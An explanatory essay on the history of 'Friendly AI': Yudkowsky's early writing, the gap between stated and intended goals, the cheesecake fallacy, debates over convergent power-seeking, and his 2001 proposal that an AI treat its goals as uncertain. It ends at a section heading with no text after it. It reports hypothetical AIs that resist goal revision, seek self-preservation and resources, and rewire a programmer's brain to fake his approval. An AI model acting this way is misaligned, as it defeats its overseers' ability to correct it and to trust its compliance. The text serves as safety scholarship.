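# Friendly AI and the gap between stated and intended goals

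## What Friendly AI meant and where the term came from

Friendly AI is advanced artificial intelligence whose actions reliably benefit people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, brought the term into use in 2000, the year he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The capital F marks a technical term. A Friendly AI need not be personable or even sentient, according to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The phrase also named the study of how to build such a machine, which most people who work on it today call AI alignment.

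A machine can follow an instruction to the letter and still defeat its purpose. Suppose that some mathematicians ask a very capable AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. More computing power would help, and computers could be made from almost any matter, so the AI converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the book-length account of Yudkowsky's early views, discusses this as a case that a sceptic would raise against any one-paragraph definition of good behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that the objection works only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, already knows that the machine has behaved badly. People use a great deal of mental complexity to make such judgements, and none of it was in the instruction to the AI. Yudkowsky thought that if an AI could come to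 understand all of that complexity, its designers might not have to settle for compromises.

The stated goal is the objective as somebody writes it down in code, words or a training signal, which here is a solution to the conjecture. The intended goal is what the people who gave the order wanted to happen, which here is a solution with mathematicians still alive to read it. A superintelligence, a machine far better than people at reaching goals in nearly every field, makes the gap between these goals dangerous. A weak machine given the same order would only fill up a hard disk. People often make the problem worse by stating a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. A shop that wants happy customers may count smiles because that is easy, and for a while the count will give some indication of how happy they are.

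An agent wants a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only because it leads to a supergoal. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a Singularity Institute article that the website KurzweilAI carried in May of that year, explains the difference with an AI that paints cars green in a factory. Painting cars green should be a subgoal of producing cars, which serves people's desire for cars. The AI should serve that desire because people have asked it to. If the factory switches to red, the AI switches too, since green never mattered in itself. But if someone has made "paint cars green" an absolute supergoal, the AI has a reason to resist the change, because a future version of itself that painted cars red would be doing worse by its current standard.

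### Warnings before there was a term

Writers worried about machines that follow instructions too literally long before anyone spoke of Friendly AI. In 1942, Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories three laws. A robot must not hurt people or stand by while they come to harm; it must obey orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must preserve itself, unless doing so conflicts with the other two. Many of his plots are about how these rules go wrong. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise the people who resist. In 1974, the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi argued that Asimov's first law works only in a robot that also has an almost infinite knowledge of what is good or bad for human beings, in the long run and in any situation that might come up.

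Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had by then applied the worry to real machines. In a 1960 *Science* article, he compared automatic machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants three wishes. A couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive exactly that, as compensation after factory machinery kills their son. Wiener advised people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, because the machine may act too fast and too irrevocably for them to intervene once they see the result.

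I. J. Good, a British statientist who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, gave a reason to expect machines that nobody could correct. His 1965 paper imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012), a director of the Singularity Institute, traces the explosion in Good's work back to 1959 and lists beside it the need for "human-friendly goals", which looks like Muehlhauser's own label for the idea.

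Wiener and Good together gave most of the argument that Yudkowsky later made. Wiener saw that the purpose has to be right before the machine starts, and Good saw that a machine might improve itself, after which nobody would get another chance to correct the purpose. Neither said much about how to choose the purpose or how to get it into the machine, and Yudkowsky wanted a name for that work.

### From a mailing list to a book

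The term "Friendly AI" came out of the Extropians list, an email forum that had run since 1991 for people who expected technology to carry them past their biological limits. In early 1999, subscribers still used "friendly" as an ordinary adjective. On 25 March, one subscriber, Den Otter (1999), quoted Yudkowsky as writing that AI "Powers", meaning superintelligent beings, were by no means certain to be less friendly than human ones, and that nobody was in a position to be choosy. Den Otter answered that people had to be choosy, and that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the whole development until he could upgrade himself.

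At a May 2000 gathering of the Foresight Institute, a group interested in nanotechnology, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked with Yudkowsky about starting an organisation. Yudkowsky formed the Singularity Institute that July with initial funding from Atkins. By September the Extropians list had a thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?", which grew out of messages congratulating Atkins and Yudkowsky. Michael Lorrey, a participant, thought the answer was fairly easy. He argued that an AI would understand that it owed its existence to people and still needed their help. It would learn how markets work and offer its services in return for processing power and autonomy. If an AI turned out psychopathic, he believed proper oversight would ensure it was put down.

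Yudkowsky (2000) rejected all of this in a reply on 5 September. He argued that Lorrey had assumed a built-in desire for independence without explaining how it would get into the machine. No one could put down a superintelligence like a wounded pet, so its builders had to decide what it would want before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky wrote in the post about what it takes "to build a friendly AI", in lower case, and at this stage he meant something close to actual friendship. The builder had to make his own altruism as rational and consistent as he could. He also had to be a friend of the AI himself, because an adversarial attitude would affect the design. If the AI was a friend, it could recover from its programmers' mistakes.

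The thread was still active on 29 September, when Emlyn (2000) posted to it, and by October the phrase had become established. A new thread was titled "`friendly AI' research", and in it Atkins referred to a talk that Yudkowsky had given "on friendly AI" at another Foresight gathering. In a post of 24 October, Yudkowsky (2000) capitalized "Friendly" and mentioned an unpublished "Friendly AI" section of a longer document on AI design. He also complained about Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who had heard the talk. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Minsky had remarked that an AI ordered to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, another old problem about primes, might wipe everyone out to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky considered this an elementary case of a subgoal overriding its supergoal, and wrote that he had given up on Minsky. Eight months later, *Creating Friendly AI* discussed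 nearly the same story, with the Riemann Hypothesis in place of Goldbach.

Others on the list found the subject premature. Damien Broderick, a science-fiction writer, guessed that mainstream AI researchers would see it as something like horse-and-buggy designers fitting a windshield against the sound barrier, though he did not share that view. Yudkowsky (2000) replied the next day that the comparison would hold until somebody built a self-improving horse and buggy. Both men were joking, but the underlying disagreement was over Good's question of whether the machines will at some point take over their own design.

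In *Friendly AI*, an undated wiki entry from much later, Yudkowsky says he coined the term, and the Alignment Forum's entry also credits him. The archived posts are consistent with that claim but don't prove it. He was writing "a friendly AI" by 5 September 2000, but he was replying to a thread whose title already used both words in one sentence. An older use could also exist in the list's early years, which subscribers had agreed to keep private. The capitalized "Friendly" and the theory that went with it are plainly his.

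In the spring of 2001 the Foresight Institute announced that a preliminary text called "Friendly AI" was open for comment. McCullagh (2001) profiled Yudkowsky in *Making HAL Your Pal*, published in *Wired* on 19 April, and the KurzweilAI article followed on 3 May. Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* came out on 15 June and described a design for an AI that treats its own goals as uncertain.

### The belief that Yudkowsky gave up

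Only a few years earlier, Yudkowsky had seen no need for any of this. He believed that a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it, whatever its makers had put into it. He told the story in a series of autobiographical blog posts in 2008, which the site Read the Sequences reprints. One of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, recounts his original argument, which Friendly AI began as an attempt to fix.

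Either life has a meaning or it has none. Write *p* for the probability that it has one, and *U(a)* for the value of an action *a* if so. If life is meaningless, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of the action is then

*EU(a) = p × U(a) + (1 − p) × 0*

and the second term is the same for every action, so it never affects a choice. One should act as if life has a meaning. Human beings are still arguing about what the meaning is, so the sensible course is to build a mind clever enough to find out. Somebody may object that this mind could exterminate humanity. But the objector must then be saying either that extermination is right, which there is no reason to believe, or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine is no worse than leaving it unbuilt.

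The algebra is sound, but the older Yudkowsky pointed out that it doesn't depend on the zero. The second term would also drop out if the value were 100, because all that matters is that every outcome in that branch has the same value. His younger self had treated utility as something that outcomes contain, when it is only a way of representing preferences among them. His more serious mistake was the unstated assumption that if anything is right, the reasoning that shows it to be right will move any mind to act. A mind might follow human moral reasoning perfectly well and have no inclination to act on it.

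Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who posted to the same list, was already making nearly this point in December 1998. Yudkowsky objected that it was odd to say both that a sufficient intelligence could recognise good and bad and that designers should build in a particular set of values. Bostrom (1998) accepted both claims. He replied that a superintelligence could figure out whatever moral system people have and how they meant it to apply to particular cases, but that the designers would still have something to define. His paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) argues more explicitly that the machine may well surpass people at moral thinking, but that its designers choose its original motivations, so it is crucial that they choose "human-friendly" ones.

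By his own account, Yudkowsky changed his mind because of a small worry of his own, after other people's arguments had failed to persuade him. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how it struck him in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. He could answer that in a meaningless world it isn't right to respect people's preferences. But people with that preference would have a motive to oppose his project and back another that honoured it, and he had counted on there being no such conflict. Atkins, who was funding the Institute, would presumably rather live too. The worry exposes a flaw in the equation, because if people have preferences in the "meaningless" branch, its outcomes are not all equal to them and the second term no longer cancels.

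So he began to ask how to write a fallback morality into a machine, in case superintelligences do not derive their motives from pure logic. That fallback was Friendly AI. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* says that in 2001 he still regarded it as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. Having the plan let him doubt his old view gradually, admitting first a ten per cent chance of error and then twenty, because doubt no longer meant that everything was lost. He dropped a 1999 scheme for an open-source crash programme to build a self-modifying AI, but he was still in a hurry, and the Institute still meant to start programming as soon as it had the money. He writes that he did not see what his 1997 proposals would really have done until late 2002, when he concluded that he was not ready to build anything.

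Memoirs of this kind can make their authors look better or worse than they were, and Yudkowsky himself warns that he does not trust his memory of his old reasoning. But his posts from the time support his main point. On 25 March, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined having enough superintelligence to arrive "at the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". In another message from that quarrel, he argued for creating an AI Power as fast as possible, almost regardless of the odds that it would be hostile, because the alternative was a growing risk of a war that would kill everyone. In December, Yudkowsky (1999) described the purpose of AI as making something substantially smarter than people and so ending human history before it "gets ugly". He conceded that nobody could know what would come next. By the following September, he was asking how to make an AI friendly.

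The posts fit less well with the idea of a mere contingency plan for a remote possibility. In September 2000 he was already telling Lorrey that one does not perform research on this matter, one gets it right the first time. He may have been further along than he later remembered, or more emphatic in public than he was in his own thinking.

### What the definitions let in and keep out

The early definitions of Friendly AI are based on behaviour. *What is Friendly AI?* calls an AI Friendly if its actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. *Creating Friendly AI* applies the term to any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and defines Friendliness as outward behaviours that a person would roughly call friendly. This definition doesn't specify how the AI works internally, and it explicitly doesn't require a copy of the human instinct for friendship,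 which contrasts with the personal tone of the September post.

The term covers a wide range of systems. An AI that runs a city's traffic can be Friendly, and so can one that manages all the matter in a solar system, if each does what is Friendly for its task. Killing a human being nearly always counts as unFriendly, but Yudkowsky allowed for extenuating circumstances, such as a doctor ending the life of a terminally ill patient at the patient's informed request. This exception departs from Asimov's first law. The term does not apply to mere tools, and in 2001 the Institute held that every existing AI was a tool.

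The definition is about behaviour, but the two texts of 2001 also specify where that behaviour should come from. *Creating Friendly AI* rules out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail once the AI improves. *What is Friendly AI?* rejects the idea of using safeguards to hold a hostile machine in check. It argues that an AI has no hostile nature unless somebody builds one, so adding restraints means fighting resistance that isn't there, and that if the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, the designers have already lost.

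A definition by behaviour still has to specify which behaviour. Yudkowsky tried to narrow the disagreement over this by imagining a planet where political parties fight violently over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want everyone to drive on the right and the Sinisters on the left, but both want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would choose whichever side actually has fewer. This resolves disagreements that rest on mistaken beliefs, but not those in which people want different things, and Yudkowsky said that he had not yet answered the question. His usual summary, an end to "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", was meant for human listeners and would mean nothing to a young AI. His ideal also went well beyond following orders, since a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had got it wrong.

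By 2004 Yudkowsky's focus had shifted from how the machine behaved to the outcomes it steered towards. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. In it, he remarked that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than anything with "intelligence" in it. Here, an optimisation process means anything that searches through possible outcomes and pushes the world towards a few of them. His chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, written in 2006 and published in 2008, uses this idea to define Friendly AI as both the knowledge needed to create a powerful optimisation process with a particular target and the resulting AI, whose motivations its makers specified. This definition excludes a machine that benefits people only by luck, which the 2001 definition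 would have included. It also divides the problem into choosing a good target and hitting it, and a project can fail at either.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig brought the idea to a much larger audience in the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. They describe friendliness as a desire not to harm humans, which is weaker than a desire to benefit them. Citing Yudkowsky's 2008 writing, they say designers should build friendliness in from the start but also expect their designs to have flaws and the robot to keep learning. They call this a task of mechanism design, a term from economics for making rules under which the players' own choices lead to a good result. In their view, an evolving AI needs checks and balances, and a utility function (the formal statement of what it prefers) that stays friendly as the AI changes.

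The later wiki entry gives the narrowest of these definitions. In it, Yudkowsky defines Friendly AI as an advanced AI successfully aligned with some idealised version of humane values, such as extrapolated volition. An UnFriendly AI specifically does not target humane objectives, as with a machine whose only goal is paperclips. Many things are neither, and the entry's examples are a rock and a "genie" that considers only short-term objectives. The entry also notes that the term now suggests a fairly independent AI that can identify for itself which large consequences are desirable.

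The traffic controller shows how much the meaning has changed. In 2001 it counted as a Friendly AI, provided that it could plan and that it served people well. Under the later entry it presumably belongs with the genie, because reducing accidents at junctions is not an idealised version of humane values. The narrower definition is harder to apply. People could use the early definition to judge any planning machine by what it did, but the later one requires a theory of what people would want under ideal conditions, however well the machine behaves. On the other hand, the early definition never said what "beneficial" meant, which a superintelligence would need to be told or to work out.

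### Why the field now says "alignment"

The Alignment Forum's entry dates the name change to around 2015 and gives no reason for it. The term "alignment" had more than one source. Stuart Russell had begun to speak of "value alignment", and MIRI titled its research agenda, released around the turn of 2015, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Russell was a professor at Berkeley and had co-written the textbook from which most students learned AI, so a term with his backing could gain acceptance in places that would not adopt one coined on the Extropians list.

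The old name had faults that would have counted against it anyway. "Friendly" suggests good manners, and writers had to keep explaining that they meant something else. In 2008 a reader of Yudkowsky's blog complained that hundreds of posts discussed "Friendly AI" but not one seemed to explain what it meant, and asked whom the AI was supposed to be friendly to. The term was also linked to its author's other opinions. According to the Alignment Forum, people tended to associate it with Yudkowsky's particular proposals for how such an AI would behave. A researcher who expected slower progress, or who wanted a machine that took orders, might reasonably have avoided it.

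The terms also differ in grammar, which probably mattered more than taste. "Friendly AI" names a finished thing that a laboratory either has or lacks, while "aligned" describes a relation between a system and something else, which can hold to different degrees. A researcher can ask how well a modest language model is aligned with its user's instructions without having any view on superintelligence or the ideal wishes of humanity. People needed a word like that once machine learning produced systems they could test. Yudkowsky himself uses "aligned" to define "Friendly" in his entry, so the old term now names one special case of the new one.

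Unlike "Friendly AI," the term "alignment" leaves open whom the AI is aligned with. An AI that does what a swindler wants is well aligned with the swindler, but it could not have been called Friendly in 2001, because the first line of that definition included benefit to humans and humanity. People who use "alignment" to mean that the outcome should be good for everyone have to say so, and they don't always. According to the Alignment Forum's entry, the newer term is also much debated.

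The term "Friendly AI" now appears mainly in wikis and histories of the subject. The Alignment Forum warns above its entry on Friendly AI that the text is severely outdated and that current researchers no longer use the term. Yudkowsky, who still writes about the problem, calls it an old term.

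## The giant cheesecake fallacy: ability is not motive

The name "Friendly AI" fell out of use, but people still repeat the arguments that Yudkowsky made under it. One of the simplest, about cheesecake, appears in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky's (2006) chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). When he announced the draft, he called the chapter the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it.

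Someone observes that the size of the cheesecake a baker can make depends on the baker's intelligence. A superintelligence could therefore make cheesecakes as big as cities. So, this person concludes, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Written out in full, the argument needs a premise that the speaker never stated:

1. A superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities.
2. A superintelligence would want to build them.
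3. Therefore the future will contain cheesecakes the size of cities.

The argument leaves out the second premise, and there is no reason to believe it. In the version on the LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* page, the speaker adds that computing power keeps getting cheaper, which strengthens the first premise but not the second.

Yudkowsky listed three arguments that people actually make and that omit the same premise, that the AI would decide to do what it is able to do. The first is that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so we should not build one. The second is that a powerful AI could develop medical technologies that save millions of lives, so we should build one. The third is that AI will be able to do nearly every job better than people can, so people will have nothing to do and will starve or watch television. He inserted the missing premise into each argument in brackets.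 Anyone who rejects the first argument because it lacks this premise must also reject the second.

The philosopher Colin Allen (2012), commenting on a later version of the chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, thought the fallacy applied to anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome. This reading is slightly too broad, because Yudkowsky objected to such predictions only when they were unsupported. Someone who predicts extinction and explains why the machine would have a goal that leads to it may be wrong, but has not inferred motive from ability alone.

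The argument about jobs is the easiest to repair, because the machine needs no motive of its own when an employer can save on wages by using it. Yudkowsky was picturing an AI that decides for itself what to do, so his point is much weaker against predictions about a tool its owner controls.

### Why an AI that can rewrite itself might not

Yudkowsky found the same fallacy in the common objection that Friendly AI is impossible because a sufficiently powerful AI could modify its own source code and break any constraint its makers had placed on it. He agreed that the AI could do this but asked why it would want to. It would judge any new goals by its present ones, like the car-painting AI that resists a switch from green to red. He compared such a change to a pill that would make him enjoy committing murder. He would not knowingly take it, even though he would enjoy the results afterwards, because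 at present he prefers that other people do not die.

The pill example covers only deliberate changes, and a machine might also damage its goals by accident while improving something else. Yudkowsky answered this with an example from chip design. Engineers cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors once it has shipped, so they prove beforehand that it works. A person picks the intermediate steps, a theorem-proving program generates the formal proof, and a simple verifier checks it. He suggested, without exploring the idea in detail, that a true AI might combine the engineer's inventiveness with the verifier's reliability and so keep its goals stable through many rewrites.

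The argument is reassuring only if the machine's goals are already good. An AI with the wrong goals has as much reason to refuse correction as Yudkowsky has to refuse the pill. In 2001 Yudkowsky listed the preservation of current supergoals among the tendencies designers should avoid, since an AI that guards its present goals cannot grow wiser about them. Five years later he used the same tendency to answer sceptics. The two positions are compatible if the goals the AI protects include having its own mistakes corrected, which designers would have to build in.

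### How the cheesecake differs from the wish stories

Nobody in Yudkowsky's giant cheesecake story asks for a cheesecake. The forecaster mistakenly assumes that a machine able to make giant cheesecakes will make them, when it may never do so. The story is easy to confuse with a wish story such as *The Monkey's Paw*, in which somebody states a goal and gets an outcome that fits the words but not the intention. The tiny molecular smiley faces in the published chapter resemble a wish story, because there the programmers have trained the machine to value human smiles.

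Yudkowsky used the two kinds of story for different steps of one argument. The cheesecake story is meant to show that the outcome depends on what the machine wants, so knowing how powerful it is isn't enough to predict what it will do. The stories about smiley faces and wishes give a reason to think the machine may want something its makers didn't intend. A reader can accept the first step and reject the second, by agreeing that motive matters most but holding that it is easy to get right. But if the first step were wrong and intelligence alone determined what a mind would do, as Yudkowsky believed in the 1990s, the wording of the goal would hardly matter.

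He had some reservations about the word "motive", which he thought carried over a human way of dividing up minds, and preferred to speak of the target of an optimisation process. A passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns, but knows where the car will end up. Similarly, a forecaster who knew an AI's target could predict the outcome without knowing the steps the AI would take. But the forecaster would first have to learn the target. The LessWrong Wiki entry calls it a natural mistake to ask what an artificial intelligence will want, as if AIs were a single tribe. It argues that the range of possible designs is too large for any general statement about them.

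### Is it a fallacy to predict that an AI will take our resources?

This advice is a problem for Yudkowsky's own warnings. The argument "An AI could turn the solar system into a calculator, so it will" has the same form as the cheesecake argument, and it looks like the sort of general statement that the wiki entry forbids.

Yudkowsky had published a reply before he told the cheesecake story. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he described some subgoals as convergent, meaning that they serve so many different supergoals that they will turn up even if nobody designs them in. His most obvious example was becoming more effective. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips can both do more with extra computers and materials, so a forecaster can guess some of what each will seek without knowing its final goal. *Convergent instrumental strategies*, an article in the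 online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an AI that its makers believe will do some sensible task. Through carelessness and an obscure error, it actually values only a certain setting in a patch of its own memory. Its goal would then be to overwrite as much matter as possible with copies of that setting, and its plans would probably look much like those of a machine whose goal was to make paperclips.

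Two later writers gave the idea its usual form. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to gain computing power and other resources. He called these incentives "basic AI drives", as Benson-Tilsen and Soares recount in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In 2012 Bostrom defined a convergent subgoal as one that would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such subgoals. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Others later added keeping one's options open, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems.

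Convergence can supply the motive that the cheesecake argument lacks, but only under certain conditions, several of which Yudkowsky stated in 2001. The goal must be one that the machine can keep fulfilling or must keep maintaining. Once the machine has achieved a goal that no later event can undo, its survival no longer serves that goal. Even in the general case, survival is only a means of ensuring that some effective entity with the machine's goals exists, and one that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would do as well. A mind whose supergoal is to end itself will not try to survive.

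The most important condition concerns what else the machine cares about. Take again the machine that could turn the solar system, people included, into computing hardware. Let *g* be what it would gain by the standard of its own goals, and *h* the weight that those goals give to the harm. It prefers conversion to leaving things alone if

*g > h*

Yudkowsky pointed out that *g* might be extremely small. If nothing in the machine's goals depends on how matter is arranged now, *h* is zero and the smallest gain is enough. In a Friendly AI *h* would be enormous, and it would not matter that most other possible machines would choose differently. A convergent subgoal, he wrote, has no "magical powers" in any particular goal system. He used convergent subgoals mainly to predict what an AI would do after its Friendliness had failed catastrophically, and he concluded that they were not a "killer problem"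 for Friendly AI. Some, such as curiosity and self-enhancement, would even be useful, since a Friendly AI would adopt them as means to being Friendly.

The prediction avoids the cheesecake fallacy when it is about a machine with open-ended goals and no regard for people. For AI in general, it needs more premises, which Tarsney (2025) spells out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* One is that training a machine to be intelligent doesn't guarantee that it has good final goals, a claim Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Another is that builders will find it hard to be confident, before they release a machine, that they have trained out its tendency to seek power. The last is that a machine with superhuman abilities that values power would pose a catastrophic risk to people, either through how it gets power or through what it does next.

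### What the critics dispute

Some recent critics dispute the claim that power is a convergent subgoal. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires. *The Veto Variable* summarises his objection as the claim that random desires produce only biases towards particular choices, not guarantees.

In a toy case, an agent must choose between two doors. The first lets it pick outcome A or B, and the second leads only to outcome C. If the agent's ranking of the three outcomes is random, its favourite is behind the first door two times in three. The extra option makes the first door the more likely choice, but a third of such agents will still choose the second. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts that some subgoals are truly convergent but does not think power-seeking is one of them.

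Tarsney himself defends part of the idea. He models an agent that faces a branching series of choices and always maximises expected utility, which he admits is a substantive assumption. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance and rules none out. In this model power is convergent, to a degree that depends on how power is defined. But it is often impossible to tell which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. A fortune and a cabinet seat both give power, and which gives more depends on what one wants to do with it. The difficulty shrinks as power becomes absolute, because an option that puts every outcome within reach is at least as good as any other, whatever the goal. The theory therefore predicts more about machines with a good chance of near-total control, the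 kind Yudkowsky had in mind, than about weaker ones.

Other researchers have tried to prove theorems about power-seeking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found Omohundro's arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical", and modelled an agent that allocates resources among separate regions of a world. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that moves through a fixed set of states collecting rewards, and aimed to show that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Tarsney objects that such proofs assume a good deal about the agent's goals or surroundings, whereas the thesis was supposed to hold across a wide range of both. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems.

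In his newer paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) goes back to Bostrom's definition and separates the claim that power would help agents with many different goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In effect, he accuses his opponents of a subtler cheesecake fallacy, that of inferring that a machine will do something because doing it would be useful.

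Yudkowsky could have used the bank robbery example himself. Thorstad doesn't rob banks because he gives the harm a large weight, *h*, and Yudkowsky said in 2001 that a Friendly AI would spare the solar system for the same reason. Thorstad says a machine could be dangerous if it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, which makes *h* too small, or if it valued some other goal so much that the gains outweighed the harm, which makes *g* too large. The two men disagree about how likely builders are to produce such a machine. Yudkowsky urged his readers not to look for reasons why a generic optimisation process would be friendly. Thorstad replies that a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is far from generic, and that the known cases of machines learning the wrong goal don't come close to supporting the argument. This is a fair objection to any forecast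 that treats an AI's goals as a random draw, since training selects them, but it doesn't show that training selects the right ones.

Thorstad also ran a small test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. The model said no and gave the moral reasons. That is good evidence that it can recognise the objection, but whether a much more powerful system would act on the objection depends on that system's motives. Inferring those motives from what a model is able to say would repeat the cheesecake fallacy, this time to reach a hopeful conclusion.

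## The first answer: an AI that treats its goals as uncertain

A machine may understand what people want and still not act on it. In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that would treat the goal its makers gave it as an attempt to describe what it should want, and would look for the errors in that attempt. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of his book, *Creating Friendly AI*, programmer errors are nearly certain, and a design that can recover from them matters more than any particular list of values.

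If the proposal works, the gap between stated and intended goals becomes one more thing the machine doesn't know and can try to learn. Intelligent machines should be good at learning, so greater intelligence would make such a machine safer.

### How an order loses its context

In Yudkowsky's Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, an AI turns the solar system into a calculator to work on the hypothesis. He argued that a well-built AI would work on it only because a citizen had asked, and would grant requests only because doing so is usually Friendly. Converting the solar system would kill the citizen and defeat even the request, since nobody would be left to receive the proof. He compared this mistake to putting on shoes before socks.

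Such an AI might still blunder by not looking far enough ahead. Yudkowsky suggested a simple safeguard, in which the AI decides how hard to think about a plan's consequences based on how many grams of matter the plan would affect. He also thought that a machine able to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice the problem, and that smaller mistakes of the same kind would show up first in the laboratory.

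Yudkowsky was more scathing about programmers who make the proof itself a supergoal, perhaps the only one. A mathematician wants the proof as a subgoal, so that somebody can read it, and doesn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. If he gives it to the machine as an absolute goal, the machine receives none of this context, which Yudkowsky called a "lossy transmission". He noticed that people often propose absolute goals out of caution, because they fear that a machine allowed to consider context will find loopholes. But the machine needs the reasons behind a goal to determine when to stop pursuing it.

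This explains what went wrong with the proof, but the same difficulty applies to Friendliness, which the programmers also have to describe to the machine. If they leave something out, the machine has no higher goal it can use to work out what is missing.

### Devils and golems

Yudkowsky described two ways that listeners in stories misinterpret wishes. In a "diabolic" reading, the listener has desires of its own and picks the interpretation that suits them. A man asks for renewed youth and becomes a baby, or asks for a long life and becomes a Galápagos tortoise. A reading is "golemic" if the listener can't tell what the speaker meant. His examples, from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, are golems that dig ditches ten miles long and polish dishes until they are as thin as paper.

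He pictured the possible readings of an order as a region of space. Readings near the centre fulfil both the spirit and the letter of the order, while those at the edges fulfil only the letter. A devil's motives lead it to choose a reading towards an edge. A golem may choose almost any reading, because it can't tell that some are better than others.

Yudkowsky thought that most people who worried about literal-minded AI were worrying about devils, and so kept adding clauses to their wishes. He pointed out that people don't need such clauses when they decide to cross a street, because they don't worry that they will interpret their own decision as an order to pave the street over or to spend the rest of their lives crossing it. He wanted an AI to contain whatever in people produces their wishes, so that it would produce the same wishes itself. He called this "unity of will".

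A machine whose only supergoal is to solve the Riemann Hypothesis has no grudge, and it may know exactly what the mathematician meant. Better understanding would fix a golem, which misunderstands its instructions, but it would not help with this machine unless the machine also had a goal that depended on what the mathematician meant.

### Four attempts at one instruction

Yudkowsky used four short dialogues to show what such a goal would have to look like. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI takes this to mean it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

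In the first dialogue, the programmer protests that this isn't what he meant and asks the AI to revise its goals. The AI understands the complaint but has no reason to care about it, and replies that revising its goals would make the universe less likely to become copies of him.

The programmer then tries a patch, giving the AI a goal above its other goals, which the AI takes to be his satisfaction with its goal system. The AI now accepts his correction about the copies at once. But it works out that he would be far more satisfied if it rewired his brain, and that whole galaxies could be turned into satisfied brains. He objects that the things he is satisfied with matter, not the satisfaction itself. The AI agrees that he is unhappy with its plan, but replies that he will soon be happy with that too. The patch has made the AI open to correction, but it has also made the programmer's approval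 a proxy for what he wants, and the AI can produce that approval without doing anything he would now approve of.

In the third version, the AI believes that its goals should come from what a sane programmer wants. The programmer's words matter because they are usually good evidence of what he wants, and his later words are probably better evidence than his earlier ones. Rewiring his brain would achieve nothing, since it would only spoil that evidence. This AI willingly agrees to change its goals, but it has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation.

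The last AI has also practised on imagined crises, which Yudkowsky called "wisdom tournaments", and has learned some rules of caution. It still thinks the programmer probably wants copies of himself, but it knows that it has got goals wrong before and that a ten-second delay does far less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake. It therefore asks the programmer, who is horrified and says no.

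This AI misunderstood the order as badly as the others did, but it saved everyone by asking before it acted. It asked because the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm a mistake would do, outweighed the inconvenience of asking. It would not have asked if it had been sure enough of its reading, or if it had underestimated how much the Midwest mattered.

### Why a machine that is certain blocks correction

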